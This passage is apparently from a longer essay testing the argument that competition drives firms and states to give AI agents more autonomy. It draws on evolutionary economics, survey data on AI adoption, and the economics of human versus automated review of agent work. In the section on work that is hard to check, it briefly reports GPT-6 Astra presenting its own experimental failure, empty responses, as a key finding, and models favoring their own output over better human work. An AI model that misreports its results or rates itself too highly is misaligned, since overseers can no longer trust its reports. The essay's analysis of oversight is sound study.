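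Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Sidney Winter's criticism of Friedman, first published in 1964, as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would favor firms that maximize profits. One requirement is that firms keep doing what made them successful. If a firm finds the best price by luck and expands on the profits, but guesses again when it sets its next price, its expansion doesn't make good pricing more common.

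Winter and Richard Nelson then developed an alternative in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Its firms follow routines, which are a company's settled ways of setting prices, hiring people or deciding what to invest in. "Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics" (Nelson and Winter 2002) describes routines as the product of both learning and selection. In some of their models, profitable firms buy more equipment and unprofitable ones shrink, but the unprofitable ones also look for better methods, so a lagging firm may improve instead of declining.

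*Interpreting Economic Change* (Dosi and Winter, 2000) calls Friedman's claim a "daring" conjecture about where some unspecified process will end up. *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) reports a related complaint, that knowing firms act as if they maximize is only a start on predicting what they will do once conditions change. This complaint is relevant to AI because conditions there are constantly changing.

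### What selection among firms requires

AI agents may be better than people at meeting Winter's requirement that successful practices last. A company that opens a tenth branch can give the agents there exactly the same instructions, whereas a good branch manager is hard to duplicate. But a new version of the underlying model could suddenly change how the agents in all ten branches behave.

The firms that do well also have to expand, by reinvesting their profits or attracting outside money. An excellent family business that pays out everything it earns stays small. A startup can lose money for years and still grow if investors believe in it, so its growth reflects their expectations more than its results.

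For competition to select better practices, conditions must be stable enough for the same practice to stay profitable. Alchian compared a manager who works by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never find the top of the mound. If conditions change, the manager can't tell whether this year's method was better than last year's, because the two were used under different conditions. For example, a company that spent 2024 learning when to trust an AI agent may have learned little that applies to the agents of 2026.

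Finally, the premise holds only if firms cannot avoid competition. Stephen Enke, who took part in the early debate, limited his version of the claim to firms in active competition, excluding isolated monopolies. A town's only hospital can be slow to adopt AI for decades without losing its patients. Hendrycks's example of an advertising company fits the premise much better, because the company has many rivals and its customers can easily leave.

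### When formal models eliminate poor decision-makers

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review half a century of attempts to check mathematically whether competition removes firms that lag. In a model by Nelson and Winter, prices are fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms fund their growth from retained profits. Under these assumptions, one kind of firm is fittest in all circumstances and takes over.

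But as efficient firms expand, they bid up the price of what they buy and push down the price of what they sell, so the firms that were most profitable at the old prices may not be at the new ones. Blume and Easley found in their model that this process may never settle, and that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. Something similar could happen in accounting. If most firms buy agents to prepare routine tax returns, the price of a routine return will fall, and a firm that kept its experienced staff for unusual cases may become the most profitable.

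Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms whose owners decide each year how much profit to leave in the business. The policy with the highest expected payout to the owners caps the firm's reserves, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt it. The policy most likely to keep a firm alive therefore differs from the one that maximizes expected profit. Blume and Easley similarly point out that higher average returns don't guarantee an investor's survival.

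A firm whose AI agents usually do well but occasionally cause a disaster can have higher expected growth than a cautious rival and still end up smaller. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a firm with highly autonomous agents has a 90% chance each round of growing by 20% and a 10% chance of losing 80% of its business. Its expected growth is 10% a round, while a cautious rival grows by a steady 5%. After nine good rounds and one bad one, the firm is only 3% larger than when it started, and the rival is 63% larger.

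Over ten rounds, about 65% of the autonomous firms suffer at least one disaster and fall behind. The other 35% grow more than sixfold, enough for the autonomous group as a whole to outgrow the cautious one. A practice can therefore spread even though it hurts most of the firms that use it. But this happens only if disasters strike different firms at different times. If all the autonomous firms rent the same model and it fails everywhere at once, there are no unharmed firms to offset the losses, and a single such failure leaves the whole group only 3% larger after ten rounds.

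Economists have a clearer answer for investors than for firms, though it depends on strong assumptions. If markets are complete (people can trade claims on every possible event), investors are equally patient, and at least one has accurate beliefs, then those with inaccurate beliefs eventually lose their wealth. They sell claims on outcomes they think impossible and buy claims on outcomes they expect, so in the long run they own only claims on things that don't happen.

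If markets are incomplete, investors with accurate beliefs can be driven out. Optimists may bid up an asset's price so far that an accurate investor reasonably chooses to spend more now and save less, and so ends up with a smaller share of the wealth. Real markets don't offer claims on most of the ways AI might succeed or fail, so we can't conclude from these models that investors with accurate beliefs about AI will outlast the optimists.

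### Productivity gaps and survival

Competition does not quickly remove firms that lag. If it did, firms in the same industry would be about equally productive, but their productivity varies widely. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India, researchers have found ratios above five to one. Plants also tend to keep their rank from year to year, so most of the gap isn't due to good and bad years.

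Some of the gap may come from mismeasurement, such as differences in the quality of workers or machines. Still, many firms evidently survive for a long time with large disadvantages, so it is hard to conclude from these figures that a firm must adopt every improvement or fail.

One reason is that a firm's survival depends on demand as well as efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's output separately from its prices. Most earlier research had measured productivity by revenue, which mixes the two. More efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue hides part of their advantage. The study found that efficiency and demand each affect survival, and that earlier work had understated both effects. For example, a concrete plant with old equipment can outlive a modern one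 if it is closer to where people are building.

Foster and colleagues also found that young producers charge lower prices than established ones, so revenue figures understate new firms' productivity. A new company built around AI agents could look mediocre in its accounts while producing far more per worker than its rivals, because it passes the savings on to customers.

Government policy can also strengthen or weaken the pressure that competition puts on lagging firms. In *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues compared Colombian manufacturing sectors in which a trade reform had changed tariffs by different amounts. Productivity, demand, mark-ups and input costs all helped to explain which plants closed, and each mattered more where foreign competition had increased.

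### Firms that adopt AI

Whether this applies to AI depends partly on whether firms that use it do better than firms that don't. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms. In these studies, adopters are mostly large, young and already heavy users of digital technology, and the estimated effects on productivity are positive on average but limited. He criticizes the studies for using words such as "adopt" and "invest" loosely and rarely stating which one their data record. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, likewise warns that different ways of measuring AI can lead to different conclusions.

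Surveys show that the process is still at an early stage. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a US Census Bureau survey to estimate that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. They also found that firms that used AI more broadly performed better, and that only 2% had cut jobs because of it.

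*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and more than 80% reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They forecast a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three, which is small compared with the productivity gaps between firms that Syverson described. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because most companies mainly buy subscriptions.

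The most detailed evidence on growth comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). The three work at Ramp, which handles company payments, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data. They matched payments to AI suppliers with employment records for 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They estimate that the third of adopters that spent the most per employee had about 10% more staff over the following two years than they would otherwise have had. The other adopters showed no detectable change.

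Adopters were already doing well, which makes the effect of adoption hard to isolate. In the year before adoption, the median adopter's workforce had grown by 6.0%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Venture capitalists had backed 34% of adopters and under 10% of the others. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared early adopters with firms that adopted later and spent similar amounts, which removes much of the difference between the groups.

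The comparison probably doesn't account for every difference between the heavy spenders and other firms. The heavy spenders already differed detectably from their comparison group in three of the eleven months checked before adoption. The timing of adoption may also reflect a firm's prospects. A startup that has just raised money might subscribe to AI tools and hire ten people in the same month, and the hiring would be wrongly attributed to the tools. The heavy spenders averaged 27 employees and paid about $34 a month for each, or roughly $900 a month in total. Spending that little could have made firms grow by a tenth, but firms may also have adopted the tools when they were already about to grow.

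Headcount is also an odd measure of success here, because a firm that used agents to double its output with half the staff would count as shrinking. The study can't show whether adopters survive longer, because firms drop out of the data once they have fewer than five workers or spend too little through Ramp. And ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so few firms have had time to fail for lack of generative AI.

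In a randomized experiment described by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, researchers gave 515 fast-growing startups access to advanced AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. Because chance decided who received the information, prior strength can't easily explain the difference. But both groups had the same AI, so the experiment measured the value of knowing how to use it. The firms were also young and flexible, and older, less flexible firms might gain less from the same information.

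Among large companies, the gains seem to take longer. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that when companies build AI deeply into their business, profitability falls before it rises (a J-curve), while productivity hardly changes. During the dip, competition favors companies that waited. An adopter may need savings to survive until profitability rises, so a technology that helps a rich firm win could bankrupt a poorer one.

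These studies mostly record whether firms use AI and how much they spend on it. They provide much less evidence on how much firms let agents do without approval, which is the subject of Hendrycks's argument. A company that buys every employee a chatbot and one that lets an agent negotiate its contracts can both count as adopters.

### Slow growth and fast imitation

Even a large advantage takes time to transform an industry if few firms have it at first. Suppose again that firms with highly autonomous agents grow by 20% a round and other firms by 5%, but that the firms with these agents start with only 1% of the market.

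After twenty rounds that ratio is about 14.4 times as large, so the autonomous firms have 14.4 units for every 99 held by the other firms, or about 13% of the total. They don't pass half until the thirty-fifth round. If a round is a year, many of the managers who first resisted the practice will have retired by then.

Imitation can be much faster than this. Suppose a tenth of the remaining business also switches to autonomous agents every round because managers copy their rivals. The autonomous share then reaches about half after five rounds and 98% after twenty. Even if both groups grew at the same rate, copying would bring it to 88% after twenty rounds. In practice copying would probably start more slowly, since at first there are few examples to copy, but it can happen without any firm going bankrupt.

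Alchian considered imitation the economic counterpart of heredity. He thought managers copy whatever successful firms have in common, partly because they can't work out the best action for themselves and partly because a conventional decision is easier to excuse than an unusual one if it goes wrong. This suggests that AI could spread even where it doesn't help. The surveys show that strong firms adopt AI first, so a manager looking for what successful firms have in common will find AI use, whether or not it contributed to their success.

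Firms can also find it hard to copy a competitor's gains from AI, even when they can buy the same software. Castellacci reports that the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it access to 200,000 pages of records from KPMG's past projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. Any competitor can buy the same assistant, but not KPMG's records. An advantage like this can last for years, which gives selection among firms more time to take effect.

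Imitation can spread a practice through an industry in a few years without removing a single firm, so slow bankruptcies are no great obstacle to Hendrycks's conclusion. But imitation also weakens his argument, because managers who adopt a practice for fear of falling behind can be wrong about the danger, and they can change their minds, whereas a firm that has gone out of business cannot reverse course.

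### Selection among states

States are said to face a harsher version of the same pressure, because no court will protect a country that falls behind. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. He argued that states have to look after themselves because no government stands above them, and that those that do so badly will suffer. He expected states to copy whatever works for the strongest, until rivals' weapons and even their strategies look much the same. He also noted that states disappear much less often than firms.

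According to Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007), about half of the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, so selection among states was once severe. Since 1945, however, states have rarely eliminated one another by force. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam after winning the war in 1975, but Iraq lost Kuwait within seven months of annexing it in 1990.

The reasons for state death also fit poorly with the premise that competition removes states that lag. Fazal found that states located between two rivals were the most vulnerable, which reflects geography more than backwardness. She attributes the decline in state deaths since 1945 largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and one of the world's two strongest armed forces, but it broke up in 1991 without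 being invaded.

A defender of the premise can reply that survival is too low a standard, because a state can survive and still lose a war, a province or influence over its neighbors. Its leaders will go to great lengths to avoid those losses. It may also be that states rarely die because they work so hard to keep up. Costa Rica is weak evidence against this, since it has no great-power rival and can rely on others to defend it, unlike the United States and China. The norm against conquest can also weaken. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Fazal argued in *The Return of Conquest?* that the norm's future depended heavily on how the war turned out.

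Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later turned to the governance of AI, developed the case for military pressure in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Most scholars use the term as a criticism, but Dafoe thinks the view is partly right and proposes a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. People and governments choose how to use a technology, but economic and military competition limits which choices can last. How much choice a historian sees therefore depends on the scale of the study. A historian studying one ministry over five years will see officials arguing and choosing, while one studying many countries over two centuries may see them all end up with similar armies.

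Competition led Japan to imitate its rivals, but only after a long delay. Japan's rulers restricted contact with the West for more than two centuries, and for most of that time the country suffered little militarily for falling behind. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand access. Within a few decades Japan had a conscript army and a modern navy built on Western models.

Dafoe's mechanism explains why states would adopt a military technology that gives a decisive advantage. It doesn't establish that autonomous AI is such a technology, and a government can't easily find out in peacetime. Firms can roughly judge from their quarterly accounts whether a technology helps them, but armies may wait decades for a war that tests their choices. Until then they have to rely on exercises and other countries' wars, so they may copy a rival's mistakes as readily as its successes.

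Current military plans look more like states imitating each other than like competition eliminating those that lag. Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones and other unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia announced plans for one later that year. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together. The military technology news site DefenseScoop reported in December 2026, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. The United States hasn't lost a war for lack of such a command, so its planners seem to be acting before a defeat forces them to. Organizing forces around drones falls short of handing decisions to AI, though, because people steer many of these drones by remote control.

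## Whether giving AI more autonomy pays

When a company lets an AI agent act without approval, it saves the cost of having someone check the agent's work but accepts the mistakes that person would have caught. The third premise, that more autonomy gives an agent's user an edge, is true where the savings exceed the cost of the mistakes. Whether they do depends on the job and on who pays for the mistakes.

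### When human review is worth its cost

Suppose that a person can check each task before the result goes out. The check costs c, the agent makes an error in a share p of tasks, the reviewer catches a share d of those errors, and each uncaught error costs the firm L. Without review, the firm expects to lose pL on each task. With review, it pays c and expects to lose p(1 − d)L to the errors that slip through. Dropping review therefore saves money if:

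c > p × d × L

Reviewing an agent's work is worth the losses it prevents, and a firm gains from review only when that amount exceeds what the review costs. Suppose a review costs $5, the agent errs in 2% of tasks, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If an error costs the firm $200, review is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $200, or $3.20, and the firm drops it. If an error costs $1,000, review is worth $16 and the firm keeps it. The same company could therefore sensibly let an agent answer billing questions alone and still have someone read every contract it drafts.

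L is only the part of the loss that the firm bears. Suppose an error does $1,000 of damage, but the firm pays a fifth of that and its customers absorb the rest. Review is again worth only $3.20 to the firm, so the firm drops it and saves $1.80 a task, while its customers lose an extra $12.80. A rival that keeps review for ethical reasons has costs $1.80 higher on every task. Here competition does favor the more autonomous agent, but only because the firm can shift losses onto its customers.

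Even imperfect liability law can remove this advantage. In the example, the firm keeps review as long as it bears more than 31% of the damage, because $5 is 31% of $16. That share is an average over all errors, including those that nobody notices or pursues. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the company bore the loss only because the passenger brought a case. If one wronged customer in five does so, the company bears about a fifth of the damage. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a startup worth $1 million has no more financial reason to prevent a billion-dollar accident than a million-dollar one.

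Human review of an AI agent's decisions adds delay as well as wages. Competition matters most for the delay, because the harm it does depends on how fast rivals are. A broker that spends an hour on approval loses little business if every broker takes an hour to answer, but it loses the customer once some rivals answer in seconds. A firm's best choice can therefore switch from review to autonomy even if its own agent hasn't improved.

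### How long agents can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much an agent can do by itself, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

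The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

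An agent that fails half the time is not ready to work unchecked, and horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but about one hour at 80%. The 2% error rate in the example above would require a 98% success rate.

Delegating work to an AI agent can save money long before human review becomes unnecessary. Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour needs eight hours for a task. An agent attempts it for $50, and she spends an hour checking the result. In half the cases, she then has to do the whole task herself. The expected cost is $50 + $100 + $400, or $550, against $800 without the agent. The agent works alone for hours and saves almost a third of the cost, but a person still approves everything it produces. Most of the commercial evidence for autonomy concerns this kind of arrangement,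 in which people check less often but still review the outcome.

The large code rewrites of 2026 are the most striking cases. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, which works out to about 49,000 lines a day. Nobody can read that much carefully, so automatic tests must have done most of the checking. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

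A company that can do this has a real advantage over one that can't. But rewrites suit agents unusually well because engineers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results, while most work has no existing version to check against.

OpenAI's figures on its own research staff suggest that agents are doing more of the messier work on their own. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks estimated at two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so some of the rise could come from better delegation. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the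 code that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with forecasts that extrapolate from METR's measure. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about twelve minutes. Yet in September OpenAI had announced, in *Research acceleration* (2026), an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true because an agent may be able to do a three-day task without being reliable at fifteen-minute ones. According to the announcement, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

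OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable anyway. The median researcher in a hypothetical survey would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them, according to EconoTimes, and by October was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices.

### How people use the power to approve

As users gain experience with agents, they tend to let them do more. In a February 2026 study of its coding agent Claude Code, reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, so they kept some oversight even though the rise in automatic approval looks like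 the gradual surrender of control that Hendrycks describes. Anthropic also concluded that people give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are delegating larger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which is too many for anyone to follow step by step.

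In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode a separate automated check, instead of the user, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97% of the agent's requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the permission system switched off. It also cites an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

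If a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors instead of 80%, the $5 review in the earlier example is worth only $2.72, even against a $1,000 loss. A human review adds even less when an automated check is already in place. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught only 6 that the check had missed. If 2% of tasks contain errors, a human review is then worth about 11 cents against a $1,000 loss, and is worth $5 only if an uncaught error costs about $44,000. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, which fits this arithmetic fairly well.

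These numbers call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and the testers worked in a mock environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The company also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more batches of code for merging, but customers chose whether to use it, and more code does not necessarily mean more value. The experiment also tested an especially tedious kind of review. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. People seem to be poor at approving hundreds of small actions and considerably better at judging a few large ones, so a firm could keep useful human review by asking for it less often.

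The switch to auto mode differs from Hendrycks's scenario in one respect. The company replaced tired human checkers with a machine that did better, whereas in his scenario overseers find nothing to correct and the company drops the checks. The agent gained autonomy from people but was still constrained, and by Anthropic's measures it became safer. It is uncertain whether the machine would catch errors unlike those in the test, particularly if it shares blind spots with the agent it checks.

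### Work that is hard to check

Agents do much worse on tasks where the right answer is hard to specify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own employees do, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded them by the standard it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* in October that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty responses as a key finding about the models.

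*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models met the employee standard in the November round either. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, however, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad trait in a replacement for a human reviewer.

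Epoch's staff had already removed one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and they now partly automate it. This suggests that automation can arrive abruptly, once a model's output reliably needs no repair. Until then, an expert must find and fix the faults even in an output that meets 80% of the requirements, and finding them may take as long as doing the work.

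Other tests of open-ended work gave similar results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, helped create an index of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. Its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the paid professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% at the index's launch, so an agent working alone would still have disappointed most clients.

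ORGWorld tests something closer to the autonomy in Hendrycks's argument, because agents must work through a simulated nine-hour day of changing duties and company rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. With gaps this large, a firm could profit from giving autonomy to the best model while a competitor loses money by giving it to an average one.

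The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, considers the newest models close to human experts at most computer work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he observes that their weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them difficult to describe. So p and d can fall together, and review becomes less valuable to a firm both because there are fewer errors to find and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

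### People, AI and both together

A reviewer can also introduce errors by overruling an agent that was right. Suppose an agent errs in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and the reviewer fixes 16 of those errors but spoils 2% of the 980 correct results. The review adds about 20 new errors, more than it fixes, so it wouldn't be worth doing even if it were free. The better the agent is compared with the reviewer, the more likely review is to increase the number of errors.

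AI already far outperforms physicians in some tests of medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it was right 80% of the time, against 47%. Those physicians would struggle to tell which of the system's diagnoses to overrule. But a simulated patient answers every question clearly and can't be harmed, so the study doesn't establish how well the system would do alone in a hospital.

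A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women gave AI a more limited role. In the AI-supported group, software scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%. The hospitals saved almost half the reading work that a fully autonomous system would save, while a doctor still read every scan.

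Only giving people an AI's advice has worked less well. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The same year, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

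That pattern supports the premise for any task at which AI clearly outperforms the people who check it. It also suggests that a firm can lose by granting autonomy too early, and that it needs to know which tasks AI already does better. Most of the 106 experiments used older and simpler systems than today's, so AI probably now outperforms people at more tasks than the experiments show.

### Withdrawing review in stages

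Utah is testing how much autonomy to give AI in prescribing drugs. On October 5, 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments.

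The short list keeps the loss from any one error small, and the stages provide an estimate of the error rate before review ends. If the AI makes no errors with 100 patients, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, since a system that bad would have a clean run about one time in twenty. After 500 patients without an error, that limit falls to 0.6%. This is probably good enough for acne cream, but 500 clean cases would prove very little for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

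Nolla presumably wants to pay for as little physician time as possible, as Hendrycks would expect. But the state set the schedule, so Nolla can't drop the physicians early just because a competitor has. The weekly sample also lets physicians notice if the AI gets worse, such as after a software update. A company that had withdrawn review on its own might have kept neither a fixed schedule nor a weekly sample.

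### Call centers

If giving AI more autonomy paid everywhere, call centers should be among the first businesses to show it, because their conversations are short and repetitive and most mistakes cost little. Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the company studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

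The reversal is real, but a drop of about 5% in nearly three years is slow for a job that many people expected to disappear. In the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, the trade association counted about 60,000 new workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) in The Straits Times. That figure also covers other outsourced office work, so it doesn't directly contradict the global one.

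Wages could explain some of the difference. Replacing a worker saves a company several times as much in Ohio as in Manila, while an angry customer costs it the same in either place. A company might therefore automate the simplest calls and send the difficult ones to cheaper staff abroad, which would reduce jobs in one country and add them in another. Whether or not this is what happened, the figures are more consistent with firms automating call by call than with firms handing whole departments to AI.

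### Whether poorly controlled AI is bad business

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary commercial motives will keep firms from giving AI too much freedom, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and they point to many ways of doing this without checking everything it does, such as alarms, automatic shutoffs and limits on what a system can access. They also want regulation to reinforce these commercial motives.

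Self-driving cars fit the claim that the market punishes companies for deploying unsafe AI well. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. The more cautious Waymo went on to carry paying passengers in several cities. But regulators, and not only the market, contributed to Cruise's failure. Crashes are also public and easy to trace to a company, so an AI agent that quietly turns down valid insurance claims would not meet the same resistance.

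In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed unintended orders for 45 minutes and lost about $440 million, which nearly bankrupted the firm. Trading firms relied on automatic limits afterward rather than returning to human traders, who would have been far too slow. The disaster therefore led to better control of trading software without reducing its autonomy.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that errors deter firms from giving AI more autonomy only while they are frequent. In the example with a $1,000 loss, review pays for itself as long as the agent errs more than once in 160 tasks. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.6%, just below that point, and the firm drops review. At the 2% rate, the reviewer caught four fifths of the errors, so 4 in every 1,000 tasks reached a customer with a mistake. Without review, 6 in every 1,000 do. The decision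 is sensible for the firm because its cost per task falls from $9 to $6, but customers see 50% more mistakes, even though the agent is much better. They are better off than before only once the error rate falls below 0.4%.

If AI keeps improving, this problem is temporary for common errors. Rare disasters are different, because a firm learns what errors cost mainly from the errors it has seen. If one task in ten million causes a billion-dollar loss, the risk adds $100 to the expected cost of every task. But a firm that has run 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of never having seen such a loss, and will probably conclude that its agent is safe.

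Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that reliability is improving more slowly than the headline results suggest. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that the models were weak at METR's open-ended tasks. They can also answer that a firm can drop human review without dropping all control. Suppose an automated check costs 5 cents and catches 89% of errors, and each missed error loses the firm $1,000. The check is then worth running as long as the agent errs at least once in about 18,000 tasks. Firms would therefore have a commercial reason to keep the automated check long after they had dropped human review, and safety would depend on how well the check works when the agent does something nobody tested for.

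## Whether AI with weaker constraints wins

The fourth premise is that a less constrained agent gives its user an edge over rivals whose agents are just as autonomous but obey stricter rules. It relies on the mathematical fact that adding options to a set never makes the best option worse. Nobody disputes this fact, but it proves the premise only under conditions that many markets don't meet.

### The larger set of options

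Suppose two agents differ only in what they may do. One can choose any action in a set A. The other must choose from a smaller set C, all of which also belongs to A. If u(a) is what action a earns for the user, then:

max u(a) over A ≥ max u(a) over C

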